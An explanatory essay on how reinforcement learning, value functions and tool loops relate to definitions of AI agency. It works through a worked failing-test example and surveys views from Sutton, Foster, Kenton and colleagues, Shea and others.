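# What distinguishes an AI agent from a generative model: reinforcement learning and value functions in action selection

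## Next-token prediction, policies, rewards and values

A generative model is a statistical model of data from which a computer can draw new examples. Large language models are the best-known kind. Developers train them on a lot of text to give high probability to the text that comes next, then sample from those probabilities to produce new text. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent usually means a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions for their effects.

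Many current systems combine generative models and agents. A language model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as further text. One proposal is that reinforcement learning (RL) and a value function turn a generative model into an agent. RL changes a system's behaviour by trying actions and making those that led to higher reward more likely. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come. The proposal's terms come from language modelling and the theory of sequential decisions, which describe the same system in different words.

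### Training on the next token

A language model works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is a product with one factor per token:

P(x₀, …, xₘ) = P(x₀) · P(x₁ | x₀) · P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) ⋯ P(xₘ | x₀, …, xₘ₋₁)

Here x₀ is a start symbol with probability 1, and every later factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the standard way of estimating these factors. A neural network takes the preceding tokens as input and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to raise the logarithm of the product over a large collection of text. Turned into a cost to minimise, the objective for one sequence is

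L(θ) = −[log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + … + log P(xₘ | x₀, …, xₘ₋₁)]

Each term is the penalty for one token. If the network gave probability 0.5 to the token that came next, the penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms); if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.61. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the total. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next. But the loss has no term for the text's purpose or for what happened after someone wrote it.

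To generate text, a program gives the network some opening tokens, gets a probability distribution over the next token, picks a token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats. The program can pick randomly in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding). A task therefore has to be written as text for the network to continue. In one of Xiao and Zhu's examples, the context is an English sentence followed by a question about whether it is grammatical and the word "Answer:". The output is "Yes" if that is the most likely continuation.

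A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction, with no later fine-tuning. A bare generative model is a base model whose output goes to a reader or a file, and which never receives an outside system's response to that output. A base model stops being bare once a program runs its output as commands and returns the results to it, even if its parameters don't change.

### The cycle of observation, action and reward

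Reinforcement learning starts from a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can change and that sends it observations. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses z for the agent's internal state and π for its policy. At each step t, the agent passes its internal state to the policy, which returns an action aₜ. The environment responds with an observation oₜ₊₁, and the agent computes its next internal state from the old state, the action and the observation.

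The environment has its own state, which the agent's observations may only partly reveal. In a code repository, for example, a bug is in some file whether or not the agent has seen that file. When the observations reveal the full state, the problem is a Markov decision process, and s can denote both the agent's state and the environment's. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. When observations are partial, an agent can often come close to satisfying this assumption by treating its full history of observations and actions as its state.

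The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward, r, is a number that scores what happened at a step. Xiao and Zhu treat the reward as feedback from the environment, while in Murphy's diagram of the loop the agent computes it by comparing its own state with a goal. The mathematics is the same either way. In practice, a designer chooses how to calculate the reward. For programming tasks, Murphy gives the simplest kind, a binary reward that depends on whether a set of unit tests passes.

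### One token or one tool call as the action

Text generation fits this loop at more than one scale. At the finest scale every token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and Xiao and Zhu write the correspondence as

π(a | s) = P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ the token about to come. The right-hand side is the ordinary output of a language model, so every language model is already a policy in the formal sense, before any reinforcement learning. The environment at this scale has almost nothing to do. In Murphy's formulation the next state is simply the old state with the new token attached, with no chance involved and no outside world. The reward is 0 at every token until the one that ends the text, and only then does the whole text receive a score.

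At the other scale, one action is a whole tool call, which is a complete command to open a file, run a test or change a line. The environment is a real one, such as a file system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", the code that makes such calls possible. The core of a harness is a tool loop, a program that runs the model's output as actions, returns the results to the model and repeats until the task ends.

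Murphy lists several changes at this scale: the effect of an action is typically unknown in advance and may be partly random, the reward may arrive much later, and some actions cannot be undone. The record of a run becomes a repeating sequence of tokens from the environment, tokens the model generated, and a reward. When developers train a model on such records, only the tokens the model generated count towards the loss.

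The two descriptions are compatible, since the probability of a tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An action such as "edit the file" usually covers many different strings, and its probability is the sum of theirs. An intermediate setting, common in training on mathematics problems, treats the whole answer as one action and ends the episode when the answer is complete. Murphy points out that this reduces the problem to a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one situation, one choice and one payoff. Value functions are mostly of interest when there are later situations to evaluate, as there are with tool calls but not in a bandit problem.

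### A failing test

A small example shows how these quantities behave. A coding system, consisting of a base model in a tool loop, is given a program with one failing test. The numbers in the example are invented for illustration.

The system can start by editing the code or by reading the error log. The base model edits the code immediately with probability 0.8, and this edit makes the test pass with probability 0.3. It reads the log first with probability 0.2. It then edits the line identified in the log with probability 0.6, which makes the test pass with probability 0.9. With probability 0.4 it edits somewhere else, which makes the test pass with probability 0.1. The run ends after the edit. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for reading the log.

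Of 1,000 runs, about 800 would start with an edit, and 240 of those would succeed. The other 200 would start with reading the log. Of these, 120 would then edit the named line, with 108 successes, and 80 would edit elsewhere, with 8 successes. The total would be 356 successes.

### Return, value and advantage

The return, G, is the sum of the rewards over a run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Murphy illustrates its effect with a corridor of three cells, where the only reward is 1, for stepping off one end. With γ = 0, only the cell beside the goal has an action with nonzero value. With γ = 1, moving towards the goal and moving away from it have the same value in the middle cell, because the agent can still reach the goal later. With γ = 0.9, the best attainable return is 1 from the nearest cell, 0.9 from the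 middle one and 0.81 from the farthest, so the shortest path is best. For the failing test, γ is 1, so the expected return equals the probability of success.

The state-value function, V, is the average return from a state onwards if the system keeps following its policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The action-value function, Q, is the average return if the system first takes a particular action and follows its policy after that:

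Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

For the failing test, Q(edit) is the success rate of an immediate edit, 0.30. Reading the log leads to a second choice, so its value depends on what the base model does next: Q(read) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The value of the starting position is the average of the two, weighted by the policy's probabilities: V(start) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.356. This matches the 356 successes in 1,000 runs.

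The advantage, A, is the difference between the two functions:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. Editing at once has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.356 = −0.056, and reading the log has an advantage of 0.58 − 0.356 = +0.224. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. In this case, 0.8 × (−0.056) + 0.2 × 0.224 = 0.

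| State | Action | Probability under the base model | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Edit at once | 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.056 |
| Start | Read the log | 0.2 | 0.58 | +0.224 |
| Log read | Edit the named line | 0.6 | 0.90 | +0.32 |
| Log read | Edit elsewhere | 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.48 |

At the start, the most probable action is not the best one. If the system always took its most probable action (greedy decoding), it would always edit immediately and succeed in 30% of runs. It succeeds in 35.6% when it samples, because sampling sometimes leads it to check the log. After it checks the log, the most probable action is also the best, so high probability is not evidence against an action either. Probability and value are different measures, and they favor the same action in some states and different actions in others.

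The choice also depends on the discount factor, γ. The reward for reading first arrives one step later, so its discounted value is γ × 0.58. For any γ below about 0.52, the immediate edit would have the higher value. With γ = 0, the system would score actions only by their immediate reward, so reading the log would have a value of zero and the system would never open it.

### The Bellman equation

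The value of the start can also come from the value of the next state, without following every run to its end. This is the content of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The value of a state is the average, over the policy's actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and p(s′ | s, a) is the transition model, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. With V(log read) = 0.58, the value of the start state is the sum of two terms. An immediate edit contributes 0.8 × 0.30, all of it immediate reward, and reading the log contributes 0.2 × (0 + 0.58).

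The equation simplifies further when actions are single tokens and γ = 1. The reward is 0 until the end and each token determines the next state, so the value of an unfinished text is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the model's probabilities. A half-written answer therefore has a definite value under a given model and scoring rule, even though it receives a score only when it is complete.

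All of these values belong to a policy. The figure of 0.58 for reading the log describes a system that reads the log and then, four times in ten, edits the wrong place anyway. To find the best attainable result, a maximum over actions replaces the average:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)]

Once the system has read the log, the best action is to edit the named line, so V∗(log read) = 0.90. At the start, editing at once is still worth 0.30, but reading the log is now worth 0.90, so V∗(start) = 0.90. No policy can do better with these options. To achieve this value, the base model's behaviour has to change in two ways: it must always read the log first, and then always edit the named line. With only the first change, the value at the start would be 0.58.

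A system that has the optimal action values, Q∗, can simply choose the available action with the highest value. If it has only the optimal state values, V∗, it also needs the reward function and the transition model to work out each action's immediate reward and the value of the state it would lead to.

### Two objectives for one policy

The base model's preference for editing at once has a plain source in its training objective. Eysenbach and Zhang set the two objectives side by side in lecture notes that did not go through peer review, though the formulas themselves are standard. In the notation of Eysenbach and Zhang (2025), in *Notes from an ICML 2025 Tutorial*, learning by imitation chooses the policy that maximises

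E[log π(a | s)], averaged over recorded pairs of states and actions,

whereas reinforcement learning chooses the policy that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], averaged over runs of the policy itself.

Next-token training is the first of these, with contexts as states and tokens as actions. Murphy therefore describes language model pre-training as behaviour cloning, the RL term for imitating recorded actions.

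Suppose that in the training text 80% of programmers in this position edited at once and 20% read the log. If p is the probability that the model gives to an immediate edit, the imitation objective is 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. This objective does not include the success rates of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, so changing them while keeping the same text would leave the best value of p at 0.8. The expected return, with behaviour after the log held fixed, is 0.30p + 0.58(1 − p) = 0.58 − 0.28p, which is highest at p = 0 regardless of what share of programmers edited at once.

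Better demonstrations produce a better imitator. In Eysenbach and Zhang's Tetris example, a policy that copies recorded games plays better when the recorded players are better, but it is trained only to match them. The return objective contains no recorded data and can specify a task that nobody yet knows how to do, such as beating a chess grandmaster. However, evaluating it requires a reward and an environment in which the policy can run, and a collection of text provides neither.

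## Definitions of an AI agent

Researchers and engineers use the word "agent" for very different systems. Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no equally standard model of the agent that acts in it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) warns against using a popular algorithm as that model, such as Q-learning, which learns the values of actions from experience. Q-learning is one way an agent could work, and we can learn little from it about agents that work in other ways.

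Whether a language model counts as an agent depends largely on the definition used. If a base model in a tool loop is already an agent, then reinforcement learning and a value function are not required for agency, though they may make the model a better agent.

### Perception, action and reward

The broadest well-known definition of an agent, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, is "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, quote it alongside two other definitions from the 1990s. Pattie Maes called an agent a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser added that it acts over time, on its own agenda, to affect what it will sense later. Critics have complained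 that many such definitions leave words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" undefined.

Russell and Norvig's definition does not mention reward, learning or goals. A thermostat qualifies as an agent because it senses room temperature and switches a heater on and off. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) write that systems that only pick from a fixed set of responses are like a single nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch. Few people would credit either with much agency.

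Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, describes a much richer system. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, looked for a model that psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and AI could share. In this model the agent sends actions to the world and receives observations and a reward, and its goal is to maximise the sum of the rewards. It has four internal components:

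- Perception turns the stream of observations and past actions into a "subjective state", a summary of the interaction so far. For an Atari game, this can be the last four video frames and the latest action.
- The reactive policy maps that state to an action, and it does so quickly.
- The value function estimates the return from that state.
- The transition model predicts which states would follow from various actions.

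Planning combines the last two components. The agent simulates actions with the transition model, scores the results with the value function, and changes its policy to favour the actions that scored well. For the failing test, the agent could predict that opening the log leads to a state worth 0.58, compare this with 0.30 for an immediate edit, and shift its policy towards opening the log.

Sutton offers the four components as common ground between disciplines, not as a test of whether a system is an agent, and he notes that a single agent rarely has all four in fully developed form. Lacking a transition model therefore makes a system an incomplete example of his model but doesn't rule it out as an agent.

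In this model, a sum of rewards must also be able to express the goal. Sutton prefers this to naming a target state, because a target state can't express a goal of keeping something as it is, or a trade-off between speed and certainty. But Abel and colleagues review results showing that a single reward number can represent a goal only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms, four of them from standard expected utility theory. One axiom requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, even ones as different as a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Another rules out some common attitudes to risk. These requirements cause no problems for a task like making a test pass.

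### Tools, goals and memory

Engineers who build products on language models usually mean something simpler by "agent". According to *agent*, a reference entry on the programming site Real Python, the term now usually refers to a system that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over several steps. The model reads the goal, reasons about the next step, calls a tool and observes the result. The system picks the steps and tools itself, whereas an ordinary program follows a path that someone wrote in advance.

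Miehling and colleagues use the same working description of an agent, a language or multimodal model with access to tools. They add that the tools determine both what the agent can do and what it can find out. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a change in software architecture from stateless models that answer prompts to goal-directed systems that run in control loops. In Chai and Railton's example, a system built on GPT-4 could check showtimes, read reviews, take account of the user's past preferences and buy a cinema ticket without a separate prompt for each step.

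Under this usage, an AI agent needs no particular training. The base model in the failing-test example counts as an agent once a program runs its commands and returns the results, even if it always edits the wrong file.

The computer scientist Ian Foster gives a similar but more exact definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), where he writes an agent as a tuple of four parts, (G, Π, M, E). G is a goal specification, which may be incomplete or change over time. Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action from goals, observations, memory and available capabilities. M is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour. E is the environment interface, meaning the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive. For the failing test, G is the instruction to make the test pass, Π is the language model,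 M is the stored record of files opened and results seen, and E is the set of commands for reading, editing and running code.

A policy generator differs from a policy in the reinforcement learning sense in what its designers had to specify. Foster concedes that a language model is itself a fixed function after training. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired condition, follows corrective steps that a developer chose beforehand. A language model in a tool loop can plan actions for a goal its designers did not have in mind.

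Foster places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures, to policies with adjustable parameters, to planners, to open-ended policy generation. Planners are not fully open-ended because they search within a model whose states, actions and goals were defined by engineers. A coding system has to learn some of this as it works, such as what a tool does or whether it can undo an action.

Foster states that a stateless language model isn't an agent under this definition, because it has no memory and doesn't pursue goals across interactions. A robot that follows a preset path isn't one either. The definition doesn't require a reward, reinforcement learning or a value function.

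Foster deliberately leaves open what it means to satisfy a goal, and the definition alone doesn't specify how strongly G must influence behaviour. An instruction in the prompt literally gives a base model a goal specification, but the model may still edit at once in most runs, as it did without the instruction.

### Behaviour that depends on effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because the same rock would have been there if the pipe were wider and water could flow past it.

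Their smallest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice, and one time in four it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change from repeated trials will go left. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule and with no chance for it to find out, wouldn't test anything.

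Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. The experimenter changes how each part of a system responds to the others and checks which decision rules change as a result. Under some assumptions, the procedure identifies both the decisions and the outcomes they serve, without anyone having to specify beforehand which part is the agent.

Whether a simple machine counts as an agent depends on what the system includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different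 policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't count, since its parameters no longer change.

In the failing-test example, if reading the log stopped helping, reinforcement learning would move the language model's probability of an immediate edit towards 1, while next-token training on the same text would leave it at 0.8. On this definition, the relevant difference is that training on outcomes adjusts the model's actions when their effects change, and next-token training on a fixed text does not.

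One reply is that if logs had been useless, the programmers who wrote the training text would have stopped reading them, so the text would have been different and the model would have copied different habits. Anyone who counts a thermostat's designers as part of the thermostat can also count these programmers as part of the base model. The base model would then get some of its sensitivity to effects indirectly from the programmers, along with any mistakes they made.

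Another complication is that a language model can change its behaviour without further training. If a prompt contains the sentence "the error log in this repository is out of date", the model might open the log less often. Miehling and colleagues build on Kenton and colleagues' definition with three conditions, which they grade by degree. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. In their grading, the thermostat has no outcome model and does not adapt. A language model has "contextual" adaptation, meaning it adjusts to what is in its context, but only the weakest kind of outcome model, built from correlations between prompts and responses. They rate an autonomous car higher on outcome modelling because it represents what steering and braking would do.

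Their grading of language models is a general judgement and doesn't come from an experiment on a particular model. To test a particular model against the definition, an experimenter could change what the actions do, describe the change in the prompt, and see whether the model's choices improve or only follow what people tend to write after such a description.

Kenton and colleagues also apply their procedure to a one-step actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic, the value function, predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to choose the action the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is accuracy, measured by −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the prediction for the chosen action. If the critic predicts 0.3 for an immediate edit and the test passes, giving a reward of 1, its score is −(1 − 0.3)² = −0.49.

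This system chooses actions for reward when analysed as a whole, but analysing its parts separately gives two agents, neither of which has the reward as its objective. Someone who modelled only the critic as an agent would conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. A value function may therefore not look like part of an agent on its own, and whether the procedure finds one agent, two or none depends on which variables the modeller includes.

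### Goals and purposes of a system's own

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), who compare systems on goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning in *Critique of Agent Model*, think these definitions leave out the most important thing. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if these structures are internal to the system. In their view, only agentive systems have genuine agency. The paper's submitter wrote in an accompanying online note that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

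Their proposed design breaks goals into smaller goals, has an identity that develops, and simulates possible actions with a separately trained world model. It also keeps learning after release, updating its own parameters from experience, according to a passage quoted by Downes, a researcher on educational technology. A coding system whose parameters stay the same from one job to the next would lack this continued learning, however well it did the jobs.

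In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that people impose these purposes on them, while living things have their own. He holds that this is true of current AI systems even when they start to pursue goals their makers didn't intend. He thinks an AI system could in principle come to have purposes of its own without being biological, and he sees tiny hints of this already.

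Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, adds the condition that an agent's goals fit together. A person at a party who wants both food and the respect of friends has to weigh one against the other in a fairly stable way. Someone who eats everything at the buffet and a moment later gives up food to impress the same friends is working against both goals. Shea treats coherence among goals as another dimension of agency, which skill at choosing the best action at one moment doesn't provide, and argues that the need for it grows as a system gets better at working out how to reach its goals.

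Requiring an agent to choose its own goals is much stricter than the other definitions, and people can reasonably reject that requirement for the purpose at hand. Miehling and colleagues require autonomy only in how a system pursues its goal, so a system can be an agent even if a person sets the goal. Chai and Railton also accept goals set from outside, such as the destination a passenger gives a driverless car. In the failing-test example, the developer supplies the goal and the reward. The system could learn to choose actions that earn a high reward and still have no purpose of its own in Shea's sense.

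### A language model with reinforcement learning and a value function

The proposal that reinforcement learning and a value function turn a next-token model into an agent differs from all of these definitions. In its strongest form, the proposal is that a system with next-token training, reinforcement learning and a value function chooses actions for what they bring about. Next-token training provides knowledge and a supply of plausible actions. Reinforcement learning, in an environment where the actions have effects, adjusts their probabilities according to the results. The value function estimates future reward, so the system can prefer an action whose benefit comes several steps later.

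This contains two claims that people can accept separately. The first is that the additions are enough to make a language model an agent, and the second is that they are necessary, so that a language model without them only produces likely text. The example of the failing test fits the first claim well. Reading the log earns no immediate reward but has a positive advantage, so a system that estimates this advantage and trains on it will learn to read the log more often. The example doesn't establish the second claim, because a programmer could also make a model read the log more often by writing "read the log first" in the prompt.

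Different sources support different parts of the proposal. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) supports the part about reinforcement learning. According to the article, the technique made agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 possible, and companies had to go beyond next-token prediction to create reliable agents. But an unreliable agent is still an agent, so this claim doesn't make reinforcement learning part of the definition. Kenton and colleagues give a more principled reason to care about training on outcomes, but their definition doesn't require a value function. Sutton's general account of decision makers includes a value function and a transition model, but nothing specific to language.

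Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, come closest to the whole proposal. They describe agency through seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and its possible behaviours
2. having or acquiring goals or a value function, and directing resources towards them
3. assigning expected values to the available behaviours
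4. selecting behaviour by expected value or other criteria
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring them
6. learning from differences between what the system expected and what happened
7. doing all of this more or less independently

This list includes the value function, choice by expected value and learning from feedback. Chai and Railton also mostly have in mind agents built on a language model. But they don't claim that two additions turn such a model into an agent, and they allow a system to have goals "or" a value function, and to choose by expected value "or other criteria". Planning and independence are separate capacities that don't automatically follow from training on rewards. Chai and Railton also recognise agency at a very low level, in a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, and in a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room.

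Under the engineers' usage and Foster's definition, a language model can become an agent without reinforcement learning, so the proposal's additions aren't necessary. Xing and colleagues, like Shea, consider them insufficient.

### Five test cases

The table applies the definitions to five systems. The same base model appears in two columns, once producing a single output for a reader and once running in a tool loop with the goal in its prompt. The chatbot was trained with reinforcement learning on ratings of its answers but has no tools. The chess program knows the rules, looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches.

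| Definition | Thermostat | Base model, sampled once | Base model in a tool loop | RL-trained chatbot | Chess program with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives and acts | Yes | Only if a prompt is a perception and text is an action | Yes | Yes, if the user is its environment | Yes |
| Sutton's common model | A fixed policy | Perception and policy, no reward | Perception and policy, no reward | Perception and a policy trained on reward | All four components |
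| Language model using tools in a loop | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Goal, policy generator, memory and environment | No | No | Yes, if its memory persists | No, if stateless | No, it plans inside a given model |
| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Only together with its designers | Only if the prompt reveals the change | Only if the prompt or tool results reveal the change | Its training process would; the finished model, only if the conversation reveals the change | Yes, once it has the new rules |
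| Goals or purposes of its own | No | No | No | No | No |

Kenton and colleagues classified the thermostat themselves, and Foster classified the stateless language model. Most of the other entries apply a definition's wording to a case that its source doesn't discuss, and some are open to dispute. For example, a chatbot that stores notes about a user and works towards that user's aims over several conversations could meet Foster's definition without any tools beyond its memory. The entries for language models under Kenton and colleagues' definition give necessary but not sufficient conditions, because a model that receives news of a change may still act as it did before.

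The chess program and the base model in a tool loop get nearly opposite results. The chess program has everything in Sutton's model, since its position scores serve as a value function and the rules of chess serve as a transition model. If someone gave it a new rule for how a piece moves, its search would find different moves without retraining, although its position scores might be out of date. But it does not meet the definition of an agent as a language model with tools, and Foster's definition excludes it because engineers specified its world completely. The base model in a tool loop meets both of those definitions with no reward and no separate value function. Definitions from decision theory and definitions from software engineering describe different properties, so a system can clearly meet the first kind and fail the second.

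### Three questions about a "bare" model

A bare generative model lacks several things, and the word "bare" makes them easy to confuse. Asking three separate questions about the model is more useful than asking whether it is an agent.

**Does the system act in a loop?** This depends on how the system is run. A program can connect a model to an environment or disconnect it without changing any parameters. In the failing-test example, reading the log is worthwhile because the loop returns the result before the next edit.

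A system can be classified by its training history, specifically by whether it was trained on outcomes. A base model and a model trained with reinforcement learning may have the same architecture and differ only in their parameters. Whether training on reward also makes reward the model's goal is a separate question.

One possible criterion for an AI agent is whether it compares predicted outcomes before choosing an action. A chess program does this explicitly when it searches through moves, and Sutton's account of planning describes the process in general. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, treats a similar ability as the essential property of agency, the ability to make counterfactual models of what one's actions would lead to.

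The five test cases give different combinations of answers.

| System | Acts in a loop | Trained on outcomes | Compares predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Base model, sampled once | No | No | Not by design |
| Base model in a tool loop | Yes | No | Not by design |
| RL-trained chatbot | Only through the user's replies | Yes | Not by design |
| Chess program with search | Yes | In some programs | Yes |

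A system can be trained on outcomes without comparing them when it chooses an action, or the reverse. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, but a program whose scoring rule was written by hand can also compare the positions that different moves lead to. Conversely, reinforcement learning can give a system such a strong habit of reading the log first that it makes the better choice every time without predicting anything about the alternative.

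The comparison of predicted results is the hardest of the three to check in a language model. Developers can see in the code whether a tool loop is running, and they know how they trained the model. But a model can write several sentences about what would happen if it edited at once and what would happen if it read the log, and then choose for reasons unrelated to those sentences. It might also compare the options internally and write nothing about them. An experimenter can test whether the written comparison affects the choice by altering one of the predicted results in the text and seeing whether the choice changes.

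## Whether predicting the next token is a way of acting

When a tool loop runs a base model's outputs as commands, they have effects, but training scored the model's outputs only as predictions. Richard Sutton, whose four-part model of an agent includes a reward to maximise, argues that such training cannot give a system a goal.

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him what people who think in terms of language models were missing. Sutton answered that reinforcement learning is about working out what to do, whereas language models mimic people. When Patel objected that the models do have a goal, namely next-token prediction, Sutton replied: "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

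1. An intelligent system needs a goal. Without one it is only "a behaving system".
2. A goal concerns effects on the world outside the system.
3. Predicting tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive.
4. A system that only predicts tokens therefore has no goal, and without a goal no output is better or worse than another.

### Goals and effects

The premise that a system needs a goal is about intelligence, not agency. Sutton bases it on the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Someone who defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts could accept Sutton's whole argument and still count a base model in a tool loop as an agent, though not an intelligent one.

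Patel quickly agreed that prediction is not a goal about the external world. He could have objected that a weather forecaster aims to be right, and that this is a goal even though forecasts don't change the weather. But a forecaster also does things in order to be right, such as checking another instrument. A base model in training does nothing comparable. It doesn't choose what to read, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters from outside. If accuracy is a goal here, it is the goal of the training procedure or of the people who set it up.

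The premise that predictions have no influence holds during training but not during generation. During training, the context at every position is the recorded text, regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose the model gives probability 0.8 to an immediate edit, but the programmer in the record read the log instead. The next context still contains the log. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, likewise notes that the model never influences its own prompts in training, and that people later sample its predictions and append them to the prompt. Once they do, each sampled token changes what the model receives next, and in a tool loop it can also change a file.

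So Sutton's premise describes how the model got its parameters, not what happens when someone runs it. The premise still gives his argument some support, because training never selected the outputs for their effects.

The following month, Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation learning is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token.

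The comparison is looser than it sounds. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the recorded programmer's. If p is its probability of an immediate edit, its expected reward is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

which is highest at p = 1. Next-token training settles at p = 0.8. To get that result from a reward, the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action, regardless of which action the model would have taken. Both versions also lack a next state that depends on the action, and both score agreement with the text, not whether the test passes. Patel accepts that matching human text is not "ground truth" in Sutton's sense. His main point is that imitation gives reinforcement learning somewhere to start, because a model with no human data could not have learned to solve olympiad problems from reward alone.

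Patel's counterexample in the interview was a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he said seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton thought mathematics was closer to standard planning than to learning how the physical world behaves, but he granted that such systems are "in some way given that goal" of finding a proof. That concession limits his argument to models trained only on prediction. The olympiad model is not a counterexample to this narrower argument, because reinforcement learning had rewarded it for correct answers.

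### Right answers and surprises

Sutton also told Patel that for a language model "there's no right thing to say". In training there is one, the token that comes next in the record. But there is no standard for new situations, because the training objective doesn't measure whether an edit works.

Sutton used this point to argue against the idea that imitation supplies useful prior knowledge. A prior is an initial belief about something, and without a definition of the right action, the belief has nothing to be about. This seems right for the base model alone. But when a developer adds a reward for passing the test, the model's existing probability of 0.2 for reading the log serves as a prior about what to try. In that case, Sutton's objection is about how well the approach will scale. He told Patel that, in practice, people who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

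The two also disagreed about whether language models predict the world at all. Sutton said that a model has no expectation of how a person will respond to it, is not surprised by the response, and does not change because of it. Patel replied that one can ask a model what the user will probably say next, and that models working on mathematics often notice a mistake and start again with another method. Sutton regarded the next token as what the model should say rather than a prediction of how the world will respond.

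In a tool loop this is only partly true. The network computes probabilities for the tokens of an error log in the same way as for its own commands, and if its training text included terminal sessions, it has practiced predicting what commands return. It gives an unexpected error message a low probability, which is a measurable form of surprise. The message doesn't change the model's parameters, but it becomes part of the context and affects the next command.

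In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton complained that the weights of language models "never change" once people are using them. Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, accepted that new context changes a model's state, which the model then uses for its next prediction. They object that this is not enough, because lasting learning has to change the weights.

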